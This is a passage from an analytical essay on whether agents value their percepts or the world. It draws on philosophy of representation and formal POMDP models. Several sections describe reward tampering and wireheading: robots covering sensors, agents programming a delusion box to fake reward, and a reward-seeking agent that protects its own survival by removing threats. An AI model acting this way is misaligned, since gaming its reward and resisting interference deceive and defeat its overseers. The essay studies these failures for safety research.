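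Fred Dretske had earlier suggested counting the routes by which an animal can detect something. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. Both routes lead to the same inner state, which then affects what the rat does. The state can't be about the image on the retina, because a rattle can produce it in the dark. It can't be about the sound either, because the sight of a silent snake can produce it. But both routes start with the snake, so the state can be about the snake itself.

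Some animals can learn new ways to detect the same thing, and Dretske used this to answer the suggestion that the state is about an image *or* a sound. If the rat learns to associate a smell with rattlesnakes, the smell will start to produce the same inner state. The list of proximal causes has grown, and it could grow again. If the state were about the items on the list, its content would change with every new association, so a content that stays the same over time has to be the snake.

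Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so there is eventually a complete list of the signs it has learned to respond to. Garson's account of function suggests a reply. The function of the rat's mechanism is to respond to whatever signs learning recruits, not to the signs on a particular list. Perception that animals don't have to learn is harder to deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske's learning requirement seems to prevent innate perceptual systems from misrepresenting, and that he later dropped it as a general requirement for content.

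Schulte's own solution can apply to innate perception. It relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception stable while the stimulation varies. For example, a sheet of paper looks white both in daylight and in a dim room. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Schulte's example of a toad looking at an object one centimeter high. The object's image on the retina is 2 degrees high when the object is far away and 32 degrees high when it is close, but the T5(2) cells fire in both cases. A small, elongated, moving object is present every time the cells fire normally, but no single type of retinal pattern is. So Schulte concludes that the cells are about the object.

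He needs two further conditions. The first is that a perception's content is its most natural normal cause, meaning the one least like a list. This prevents the cells from being about a long list of possible retinal patterns. The second is that if several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate one, which makes the toad's perception in the potassium case about redness.

Garson replies that a constancy mechanism is only one way of connecting many stimulations to one inner state. Dretske's argument covers any such connection, including the rat's combination of sight and hearing, and Schulte gives no argument for the narrower requirement. Garson prefers the more general theory, though Schulte can say that he is explaining only perception. Garson also considers it ad hoc to rule out lists by stipulation, when Dretske could instead point out that some animals keep learning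 new signs. He doesn't think the potassium case is about distance. Everyone agrees that the toad's perception is of the insect, and the question is which of the insect's properties it represents. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) answers that Garson's criticisms fail and defends his own solution over Dretske's.

Balthazar argues that a constancy mechanism settles what a perception is about only if the animal's ancestors actually needed it. If they lived where a given object always produced the same pattern on the retina, both the object and the pattern were present every time, so their history can't settle which one the perception is about. Balthazar also argues that a visual system faces a harder task than Schulte's example suggests. A white object in dim light can reflect light of the same intensity as a gray object in bright light, so the system has to separate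 the object's color from the lighting. He thinks that even in a system with color constancy, some proximal stimulation fits Schulte's requirements as well as the distal object does.

These philosophers all start by assuming that the toad perceives something outside itself, so their agreement on this isn't independent evidence for it. But Dretske's and Schulte's proposals do identify a real difference between creatures. In some, an inner state keeps tracking a distant thing through many changes in sensory signals, while in others only one kind of signal ever produces the state.

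### What a thermostat lacks

Dretske conceded that his solution doesn't work for the simplest creatures. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets seem to have misrepresented where the sediment is, but their function could instead be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did perfectly. The bacteria have only one way of finding the sediment, and Dretske could find no principled reason to prefer one description to the other. He concluded that such a creature has no clear capacity for misrepresentation. Adding a light sensor wouldn't be enough, because the inner state could then be about either of the two signals rather than the sediment.

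A thermostat with one temperature sensor is in a similar position. If someone holds a candle near it, the heating goes off and the room stays cold. The homeowner will say that the candle fooled the thermostat, because people buy thermostats to heat rooms. But the device would behave the same way whether its job was to keep the room or its sensor at 20 degrees. The purpose of heating the room belongs to the people who designed and bought the thermostat.

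The argument that agents value only their signals is partly right about thermostats, burglar alarms and other devices with one fixed way of detecting what they respond to. Insisting that a thermostat wants a warm room does not refute it. But the argument claims that the thermostat's goal is proximal, and there may be no fact about whether it is proximal or distal, since the device may contain nothing that favors either the sensor or the room.

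The concession also doesn't extend to agents in general. The thermostat's case is unclear because it has one fixed channel. The kangaroo rat isn't limited in this way, though it too gets all its evidence through its senses. If relying on sensors were enough to make a goal proximal, it would make no difference how many sensors an agent had or whether it could learn to use new ones.

### From beliefs to goals

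Neander, Dretske and Schulte were explaining perception in the arguments about toads and rats. Applying their criteria to goals extends their work and needs its own defense.

David Papineau's theory applies directly to desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the object of a desire is the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. The desire for food is for food because it led our ancestors to get food, which helped them survive. But people can want sex without wanting babies, even if babies are the reason the desire evolved. They can also want it to rain tomorrow, although the desire can't make it rain. And they can want something nobody has ever wanted before, such as the entry's example of dancing around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing two carrots as horns. Papineau can say that people form new desires by combining familiar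 concepts, but then history explains only the concepts they combine.

A similar choice between history and present behavior comes up for artificial neural networks, which learn from examples. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an AI researcher and a philosopher, considers a pattern of activity in a network that usually occurs in response to horses but sometimes to a cow at night. Someone who looked only at correlations would conclude that the pattern means "horse or cow at night". The dialogue suggests asking what training optimized the pattern to respond to. One commenter preferred to look at the network's predictions. If it confidently predicts that a flashlight will reveal a horse, and the light reveals a cow, the network was wrong about the animal.

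A similar test of present behavior applies to goals. On this extension of Dretske's idea, a goal is distal to the extent that the agent pursues the same thing through changing channels of information and discounts a channel it knows to be compromised. Suppose a driver wants enough fuel to get home and knows that her gauge is stuck at "full". She estimates the fuel from the distance she has driven, or listens for the engine to sputter, and she stops for gas even though the gauge still reads "full". She could also learn to use a new kind of sensor, such as one that measured the weight of the tank.

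A goal can meet the requirement to use many channels and still fail the requirement to discount compromised ones. Suppose the stamp robot has a camera, an inventory sensor and a scale, and it values the sum of their readings. It will use every channel and switch between them whenever one reading becomes easier to raise. But if someone slides a photograph in front of the inventory sensor, the robot will welcome it as an easy way to get a high reading, even when it knows about the photograph.

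For a robot that values stamps, discounting the sensor follows from its goal and an accurate world model. Let $n$ be the number of stamps it has, $r$ the reading from the inventory sensor, and $k$ everything else it knows, including the weight on the scale and the fact that the photograph completely blocks the sensor. The reading now tells it nothing more about the stamps:

$$P(n \mid r, k) = P(n \mid k).$$

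If the scale shows five stamps and the sensor reads fifteen, the robot expects to have five. It needs no special rule against photographs, because it cares about the reading only as evidence of how many stamps it has.

The criterion is less able to rule out that the robot values its internal count. A robot that valued its count would also combine its channels and ignore a sensor it knew to be covered, since a well-designed program doesn't add fake stamps to the count. To tell it apart from a robot that values stamps, someone would have to offer to change the count directly, as Soares's experimenter did.

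The agent also has to *know* that the channel is compromised, since even a robot that cares only about stamps can fall for a photograph. A refusal isn't conclusive either. A robot might turn down photographs because its designers trained it to avoid photographs, and still take a mirror that doubled its readings. The criterion is therefore a matter of degree, and an agent that rejects many unfamiliar kinds of fake meets it better than one that rejects a single familiar kind. (Experiments on trained AI systems can separate the signal from the fact in similar ways.)

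Even when a goal is clearly about something in the outside world, it may not be the goal people assume. A robot that ignores photographs but collects forged stamps is pursuing pieces of paper in the world, though not the ones its owner wants. Similarly, there is a dispute over whether the toad's cells represent a worm, a meal or a small moving object, but all three are outside the toad.

### Goals about things that don't exist

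The robot's stamps exist, but people sometimes value things that don't. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, discusses this in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he models a person as an agent whose utility depends mostly on latent variables, such as trees and other people. He also insists that people care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. For example, he wants people he will never meet to be happy, and he may never learn whether they are. Someone could also pay to have their name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft leaving the solar system, and care a great deal whether the name was really there, without ever being able to check.

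An agent can act on such a goal without calculating how good the whole world is. Suppose its utility is a sum of terms, $\sum_i f(X_i)$, where each $X_i$ is something it cares about, and its decision affects only $X_3$. Then it only has to compare the values of $f(X_3)$ under its options. It still cares about the other $X_i$, though it may never think about them.

A person has to specify what they value in terms of their own model of the world, and that model may be wrong about what the world contains. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to think they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what anyone who wanted to help this person should do. Wentworth even says that talking about his values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. His pointers problem is to find out which things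 in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

He expects some cases to be easier than others. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice the same pattern. "Ghost" probably doesn't refer to any such pattern.

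Someone who wants ghosts to be happy has a goal about ghosts, even though ghosts don't exist. A defender of the argument about percepts might say that this goal can only be about an idea in the person's head, and that perhaps all goals are like this. But the person already has the idea, and a drug that made them certain that ghosts were happy wouldn't give them what they wanted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm used such cases to argue that being about something can't be a physical relation, because a physical relation, such as the sun shining on a garden, requires both things to exist.

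A common reply to Chisholm is that people build such concepts out of concepts of real things. A unicorn is a horse with a horn, and a ghost might be a dead person who still has feelings. Someone who wanted ghosts to be happy would then want any dead people who still have feelings to be happy. If there are none, a helper has nothing to do. This reply makes Wentworth's type error seem avoidable in simple cases. But philosophers disagree about whether most concepts break down into simpler ones. Some scientific concepts are also harder to break down than the concept of a unicorn, such as phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released by burning.

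A reviewer of Wentworth's post suggested a formal approach. People don't have one fixed model of the world, since they keep learning, so their values need to make sense under many different hypotheses. The reviewer starts with a rough model that has a set of states $S_{\text{ont}}$ and a reward function $r$, which gives a value to each of those states. Each detailed hypothesis has its own set of states $S$ and a map $\iota$ that translates each detailed state into a state of the rough model. The value of a detailed state $s$ is then

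$$r(\iota(s)).$$

For example, someone might want their neighbors to have enough to eat. The person's rough model of the world contains neighbors and food, and more detailed hypotheses can differ about what food is made of. If each hypothesis includes a translation into the rough model, the person can change their mind about chemistry and still want the same thing.

Whether this helps with ghosts depends on the rough model, which never changes. If it allows for a world with no ghosts, a hypothesis without ghosts can translate into that state. If it requires ghosts, every hypothesis the person can consider must include something that counts as a ghost. The reviewer also leaves open how much such an agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations, as they might if they differed only on whether the ghosts were happy.

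## Mathematical models of agents that value percepts or the world

AI researchers write goals about percepts and goals about the world as formulas, so that they can calculate what an agent would choose. With these formulas, the defender can also make a better argument than the one from access. For any goal about the world, one can construct a goal about the agent's own history that leads to the same choices.

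### Two utility functions

Much of this work uses a model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state $s$, which the agent can't see. The agent takes an action $a$, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation $o$, a percept whose probability depends on the new state. A percept-valuing agent has a utility function $u(o)$, and after history $h$ it ranks its actions by

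$$\sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\,u(o).$$

A world-valuing agent has a utility function $u(s)$ and ranks its actions by

$$\sum_s P(s \mid h, a)\,u(s).$$

These are general versions of the two stamp formulas. If the agent plans several steps ahead, $o$ stands for all the percepts it will receive and $s$ for everything that will happen. Both agents use the history as evidence, but they differ in what $u$ takes as input.

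The probabilities $P(s \mid h)$ make up the agent's belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) give an example in which this state contains more information than the latest percept. An agent is in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, the other three look the same, and the agent initially believes it is equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west. If it doesn't see the goal, its probability of being in the last square rises from 33% to 45%. If it tries again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability rises to 74%. The agent sees the same thing both times, but its beliefs change because it also knows what it did and how the squares are arranged.

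Suppose that the stamp robot has no stamps and one move left. It can try to buy a stamp, which succeeds 90% of the time, or it can cover its sensor with a picture of 100 stamps. A robot that values stamps scores buying at 0.9 and covering at 0, so it buys. A robot that values the sensor reading scores buying at 0.9 and covering at 100, so it covers the sensor. The first robot would still buy if the chance of success were 1%, and the second would still cover its sensor if buying were certain to get it 99 stamps.

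### Rewriting a goal about the world

The world-valuing robot's scores depend only on its history and its world model, and a defender can build an argument on this. Let $h$ be the full history at the end of the robot's plan, and define a new utility function on histories:

$$U(h) = E[u(s) \mid h] = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,u(s).$$

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that picks each action on the basis of the history so far. The expected utility of following it is

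$$E_\pi[u(s)] = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,u(s) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,U(h) = E_\pi[U(h)].$$

The term $P(s \mid h)$ doesn't depend on the policy, because $h$ already lists every action the robot took. So every policy gets the same score from $U$ as from $u$, and the same policies are best under both. This holds only if the world model stays fixed, since its probabilities are part of $U$.

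Researchers have used versions of this result for decades. Kaelbling and colleagues turn a reward $R(s,a)$ for being in a state into a reward for having a belief state $b$:

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s, a).$$

They admit that this looks strange, because the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states." They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so the probabilities in $b$ are the true probabilities of the states. The reward for the belief therefore equals the expected reward for the actual state. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an agent can achieve the same best return whether it acts on its whole history or only on its current belief state.

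A forum post, *Save the princess: a tale of AIXI and utility*, has a similar lemma for agents like AIXI, which consider every computable environment. It shows that separate utility functions for each environment can be converted into a single utility function on histories that expresses the same preferences. The conversion divides by a probability that no program can compute exactly. A program can approximate the original utilities from below, with estimates that never decrease, but because of this division, its estimates of the converted utilities may rise or fall.

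A defender can now argue that $U$ describes the robot's goal as well as $u$ does. Since $U$ depends only on the robot's history, the argument goes, the robot must value its history, and talk of stamps is just a convenient summary. This argument is better than the one from access because it starts from a theorem.

But the theorem doesn't give the defender a utility function on percepts. Suppose the picture shows only one stamp. The sensor then reads one whether the robot buys a stamp or covers the sensor, but $U$ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no function of the percept alone can match $U$. The difference comes from the action, together with the robot's knowledge of what the action did.

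If the robot valued histories of actions and percepts, as the defender could still claim, its values would change whenever its model did. Suppose an engineer corrects the model to account for forgeries, which make up half of the seller's stamps and which the sensor counts as stamps. The value of the history "bought one, sensor reads one" falls from 1 to 0.5, even though its actions and percepts are the same and the robot wants what it always wanted. A robot that valued the reading would still give that history a 1.

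An ideal reasoner would never need an engineer's correction, because its model would cover every possibility in advance. Evidence of forgery would become part of its history, and $U$ would never change. But two such reasoners could both want stamps and still have different $U$s, because they started with different opinions about how common forgeries are. The defender would have to say that they want different things, when the obvious description is that they disagree about the seller.

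One can also do the rewriting in the other direction. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, studies agents that have preferences over observations and shows how to convert these into a reward on states. Leaving out some details, the converted function is

$$u'(s) = \sum_o P(o \mid s)\,u(o),$$

the utility of the percepts that the state can be expected to produce. For the robot that values its reading, $u'$ is 100 in any state where the picture covers the sensor. If the first rewriting showed that the stamp-valuing robot really values its history, this one would show that the reading-valuing robot really values the position of a picture in the outside world. A defender who relies on the first has no good reason to reject the second.

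The two ways of writing a goal also pose different problems for the agent's designer, as Alex Mennen discusses in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. A designer can write a utility function on histories that penalizes actions that look like tampering, but the penalties have to be perfect, since the agent will exploit any gap. Mennen proposes defining utility on the program that runs the world, together with the agent's actions. The agent doesn't know which program that is, so it averages over all the programs that fit its history. If it covers its sensor, the programs that fit its history are ones in which it has a covered sensor and no new stamps, so it scores low without a special penalty. One comment on the *Save the princess* post adds that this lets an agent care about things it can never observe, such as whether the world's program is printing zeros on a hidden part of its tape.

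Mennen concludes that his agent is in no danger of wireheading. This depends on a utility function that can find the stamps in any program, which would be hard to specify. Another comment on the post adds that if the real world is more complex than any program the agent can consider, the agent will settle on programs that predict its percepts well but may be wrong about the stamps.

The rewriting result does limit what behavior can show. A robot with no world model, only a table listing $U(h)$ for every possible history, would choose exactly as the stamp-valuing robot does, as long as the model used to compute the table stayed correct. To find out whether it valued stamps, someone would have to look inside it or wait for the world to change in a way the table didn't cover.

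### What each agent would pay to know

The two kinds of agent also want different information. Suppose the robot owns an album, and its sensor shows 10 stamps. There is a 20% chance that the sensor is wrong and the album is empty, but the sensor will show 10 in either case. A dealer offers 5 stamps that are certainly real in exchange for the unopened album.

If the robot values stamps, keeping the album is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ and swapping it is worth 5, so it keeps the album. Now suppose it can weigh the album first. If the album is full, which has a probability of 80%, the robot will keep it and have 10 stamps. If it is empty, the robot will swap it and have 5. The expected number is

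$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9.$$

Weighing the album raises the expected number of stamps from 8 to 9, so the robot would sacrifice up to one stamp to do it. Wei defines the value of information this way, as the difference in value between the best plan and one made as if the agent couldn't learn from future observations.

If the robot values its sensor reading, keeping the album is worth 10 and swapping it is worth 5, whatever is inside. Weighing the album can't change the robot's choice, so the robot would give up nothing to do it. It would still value finding out whether the sensor was about to fail, because that would affect the reading.

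The same example shows how much $U$ differs from a value placed on the sensor's reading. The sensor shows 10 in every version where the robot keeps the album, but $U$ is 8 if the robot hasn't weighed the album, 10 if it has weighed a full album, and 0 if it has weighed an empty one.

A geometric fact explains the extra stamp. Let $p$ be the robot's probability that the album is full. The best it can do is

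$$V(p) = \max(10p,\ 5).$$

The graph of $V$ is flat until $p = 0.5$ and then slopes upward, which makes it convex. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best achievable value is always a convex function of the agent's beliefs. An agent that is nearly certain about the state of the world can pick an action that suits that state, while a less certain agent has to compromise. They note that gathering information makes sense only when the agent gains more from it than it gives up to get it.

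It follows that a world-valuing agent has no use for information it can't act on. If the dealer leaves, the robot has to keep the album. It expects 8 stamps whether it weighs the album or not, and will no longer pay anything to weigh it. Some designers do build agents that value information for its own sake. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) gives a general form for their reward:

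$$\rho(b, a) = R(b) + \alpha \sum_s b(s)\,r(s, a).$$

The sum on the right is the expected reward from the world, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The term $R(b)$ depends on the belief state itself, and might measure how certain the agent is. A robot with such a term could pay to weigh the album after the dealer had gone, only to become more certain. In Wei's analysis, a reward for gaining information can distract an agent from its task.

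The formula separates valuing a belief from valuing what the belief is about. The value of a belief state is an average of the values of states, weighted by the probabilities the belief assigns to them. A measure of certainty isn't such an average. It would be equally high for a robot certain that its album was full and for one certain that its album was empty. When Kaelbling and colleagues rewrite a reward for states as a reward for beliefs, the result is always an average of this kind, so the rewriting doesn't make their agent want to believe things.

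### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied whether an agent that could choose its own percepts would do so. They used an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and its surroundings. At each step, the agent sends an action to the surroundings and a program $d$ to the box. The surroundings produce an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. At first, $d$ leaves the observation unchanged.

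*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses similar notation, but only for reward. A principal, such as a judge at a chess match, emits an inner reward of 1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. The agent sees only the output of a function $d_s$ applied to this inner reward. If the agent has rigged its reward sensor, $d_s$ turns every inner reward into a 1, so the reward the agent sees no longer depends on who won.

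Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent, all patterned on AIXI. The reinforcement-learning agent has a utility equal to its latest reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. It can program the box to make every reward 1. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and doing without it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1 - p)$, so the agent will use the box by the time that

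$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

For example, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work needs to be at least two-thirds sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and that utility counts for less the longer the agent takes. Ring and Orseau define "reaching the goal" by the agent's observations. If some short string of observations counts as success, the agent can program the box to produce that string. Suppose the string has three observations, and reaching the goal without the box would take ten actions. Ring and Orseau's bound implies that the agent will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

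The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes mistakes because the real world is complicated, so once it believes that there is a box, it programs the box to output something simple and predicts that output.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, so it seeks observations it can't predict. It learns nothing from the output of a box it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best possible agent of this kind won't use the box consistently, because that would cut it off from surroundings it can still learn from. They present all these results as arguments, not full proofs.

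The three agents that use the box are percept-valuing, and Ring and Orseau say such agents aren't inherently interested in their environments. As with AIXI, this lack of interest follows from how researchers defined the agents' utility functions. Every agent in the paper gets all its evidence through the same channel, so the channel can't be the reason one of them avoids the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent shows that an agent's choices can be misleading evidence of its values. Its utility depends only on its history and its initial probabilities, so by the definitions above it isn't a world-valuing agent. It still avoids the box, because only the outside world can surprise it. A stamp robot that valued surprising percepts would also turn down the photograph, since it would already know what was in the picture.

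Percept-valuing agents may also do a great deal in the world. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can read and alter the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a box then has unlimited reward as long as its program stays intact. They argue that, under certain conditions, it will behave just like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can still watch for threats while using the box, because it only has to fake the reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can't see threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

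Death can matter differently to an agent that values the world than to one that values reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where a safe action always earns a reward of 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the agent's history. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, because the agent gets no reward after its history ends. But a stamp-valuing robot could accept its own end if that put enough stamps in the album. Writing its goal as a function of histories requires assigning utilities to histories that stop early, which Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI allows.

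### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* is a reply to Ring and Orseau. He proposes building the agent in two steps. The agent first learns a model, $q$, of its environment from its actions and observations, preferring short models that make its history probable. It then computes its utility from the model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z).$$

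Here $z$ is one possible history of the model's hidden variables, and $u_q$ is the utility the agent would have if $z$ were the actual history. The formula has the same form as the rewriting result. Hibbard's $u$ is formally a function of histories, like the utilities of Ring and Orseau's agents, and he uses it to design an agent that avoids the delusion box.

His first example is a tiny world with three variables, $x$, $r$ and $v$, each either true or false. At each step, they change according to these rules:

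$$x_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = x_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both". The rule for $x$ holds with probability 0.99, and the rest of the time $x$ takes the opposite value. The agent sees $x$ and $v$ but never $r$. It also has a delusion box, which lets it set its two observations to any values. At each step, it guesses a value and scores 1 if the guess matches $r$.

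The agent has to discover that $r$ exists. Its observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps, which two true-or-false variables can't track because they have only four combinations. If the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, it usually finds that the cycle has continued in the meantime, so something other than its observations must be tracking it. Hibbard wrote a program to check 1,458 candidate sets of simple rules, and only the true rules fit. He says that with enough training the agent will very probably find them, though a run of coincidences could mislead it.

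Hibbard proves that once the agent has the right model, it won't use the box. Its expected score for a guess is the probability that $r$ has that value, given its history. While it watches, it can score very well, because $r$ always equals the $x$ of the previous step. If it overwrites its observations, it has to rely on the cycle, which has a 1% chance of being disrupted at each step. After 69 steps, the chance that the cycle is still undisturbed is below one half, and in the long run the agent's guesses will be no better than coin flips. The agent can predict this with its model, so it keeps watching.

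One might suspect that this works only because the agent can't see $r$ and so has no way to fake it. In Hibbard's second example, the agent's utility concerns a variable that it does see. The variable takes a random value, keeps it for four steps and then takes another. The agent scores 1 whenever the action it took one step earlier matches the variable. It can be sure of a match on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the remaining one, so its average is

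$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875.$$

If the agent used the box to fake its observations, it would lose track of the variable, and its average score would fall to 0.5. A second agent, which differs only in what it values, scores 1 when its action matches what it *sees*. It could use the box to make its observation match its action every time and always score 1. The two agents have the same sensor and the same model of the world, but using the box lowers the first agent's average score per step by 0.375 and raises the second's by 0.125.

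This works only if the history includes the agent's actions. If $u(h)$ depended only on observations, the agent couldn't take into account that it had produced them itself. Hibbard says his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's because their agents' utilities depend only on observations.

He also proves that such an agent won't change its utility function to one that the box would satisfy, assuming that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges the change by its present utility function, which gives a low score to a future spent in the box. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard gives this as his own reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relations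 with his wife, which he values now.

Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from two examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents avoids delusion. His agent also has to start with a description of what it values, which it matches against the model it learns. In the first example, the description "the environment variable that is not observed" fits exactly one variable, but in another world it might fit several or none. Someone who wanted an agent to value John Smith's health would have to describe John Smith and health before seeing the agent's model, and do it well enough for the agent to find both in that model.

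The agent's reason to keep watching also disappears in a deterministic world. If the rule for $x$ always held, an agent that had learned the cycle could block its sensors and still guess correctly forever. This weakens Hibbard's result as a guarantee that agents will keep their sensors clear, but it doesn't make the agent value percepts or give it a reason to use the box. Finally, the agent's model has to be accurate. Hibbard gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

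### Tampering with inputs and with beliefs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) sought more general results than Hibbard's, using diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. However capable an agent is, it can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has a reason, so the diagrams can rule out a motive for tampering but can't establish one.

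The running example is a grid on which an agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can tamper with its view by visiting one particular square. Each visit adds a fake diamond that stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to collect four fakes and then go and look at the goal area.

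Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering, which they define as changing the relationship between the task-relevant facts and the observation beyond the range the designer intended. Turning the camera changes what the agent sees but isn't tampering, because a designer would expect it. When the agent and its reward function share one set of observations, tampering also blinds the agent. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can fool that camera and keep its own view clear, which makes tampering more attractive.

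One solution is to base the reward on the whole history. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, a designer can reward the agent only for following it. In one version of the grid, the sequence is to step up, step right and stop. Everitt and colleagues point out that this solution isn't much use, because a designer who already knew the right sequence could program it directly. But it shows that a reward based only on actions and observations needn't encourage tampering.

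Their other solution is Hibbard's, which they describe as basing the reward on the agent's beliefs. Fake diamonds don't help an agent that knows they are fake. But the agent might tamper with its beliefs instead, depending on the details of the design. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in a state by the numbers (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same confidence by (0.1, 0.9). A reward function computed from these numbers would encourage opposite behavior after the change, even though the world was the same. An agent that foresees this may want to preserve its model so that its later choices still serve its present goal.

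Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current model will go on choosing its actions. This agent has no reason to influence its future model if the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. So an agent whose reward is based on its beliefs doesn't necessarily want pleasant beliefs.

The rewriting result helps to explain this. Let $m$ be the agent's current model and $m'$ the model it will have after taking action $a$. An agent that values the world scores the action by

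$$E_m[u(s) \mid h, a].$$

An agent that values its own future estimate scores it by

$$E_m\big[\,E_{m'}[u(s) \mid h'] \,\big|\, h, a\,\big],$$

where $h'$ is its later history. If $m'$ and $m$ are the same, the two scores are always equal, which is why the theorem needs a fixed model. They come apart if an action can corrupt the model, as in the offer to make the robot predict a million stamps. The first formula scores that offer at 5 and the second at a million.

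According to Everitt and colleagues, basing reward on beliefs solves the problem of input tampering only if the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the agent has done the task. If the function is wrong about some belief states, the agent may gain by getting into those states. They also note that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a reward based on beliefs can't capture any task that a reward based on histories couldn't. If nothing in the agent's history distinguishes real diamonds from fakes, its beliefs won't distinguish them either. The agent on the grid, however, can learn where the diamonds really are, because it starts with a clear view and can remove the fakes later.

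## What an agent can learn about its goal from signals

Hibbard's agents and the stamp robot start out with a description of what they value, but many learning systems don't. Suppose instead that the robot's owner wants only stamps with ships on them. She never tells the robot this, but she presses a reward button whenever it brings her one, and the robot has to work out from the presses what to collect. If every ship stamp so far happened to be blue, the presses would fit the goal of bringing her blue stamps equally well, and they would also fit the goal of getting the button pressed.

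This is a real difficulty, but it differs from the argument that agents can value only their percepts. How serious it is depends on the role the signal plays in the agent's goal. In the textbook view of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, the signal is the goal. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), for example, the agent's goal is to receive as much reward as possible, so in a sense the goal never changes, though the causes of reward differ from task to task. A robot of this kind has nothing to learn about its goal, because it seeks button presses and ship stamps are one way to get them.

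The alternative is that the signal is evidence about the goal, as a fuel gauge is evidence about fuel.

### Rewards that count when nobody sees them

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, study agents whose rewards are sometimes hidden from them. They use a model called a monitored Markov decision process. At each step, the environment assigns a reward $r^E$ to what the agent did. A separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees this number or only a blank. The monitor can also hand out a reward or charge of its own, $r^M$, which the agent always sees. The agent's task is to maximize the expected value of

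$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^E_t + r^M_t\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum includes every $r^E$, seen or unseen.

Their example is a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts next to the small coin. A button turns the monitor on, and while it is on, the agent sees the reward for any coin it takes but gets a penalty of 1 at every step. With the monitor off, it still gets the reward but doesn't see it. As long as the agent doesn't discount the future too heavily, the best policy is to take the large coin and leave the monitor off.

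Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the small coin is worth 1 and is one step away, the large coin is worth 10 and is four steps away, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The small coin is then worth 1 at the start, and the large coin is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. If pushing the button takes no time, keeping the monitor on for the whole trip costs

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 \approx 3.44,$$

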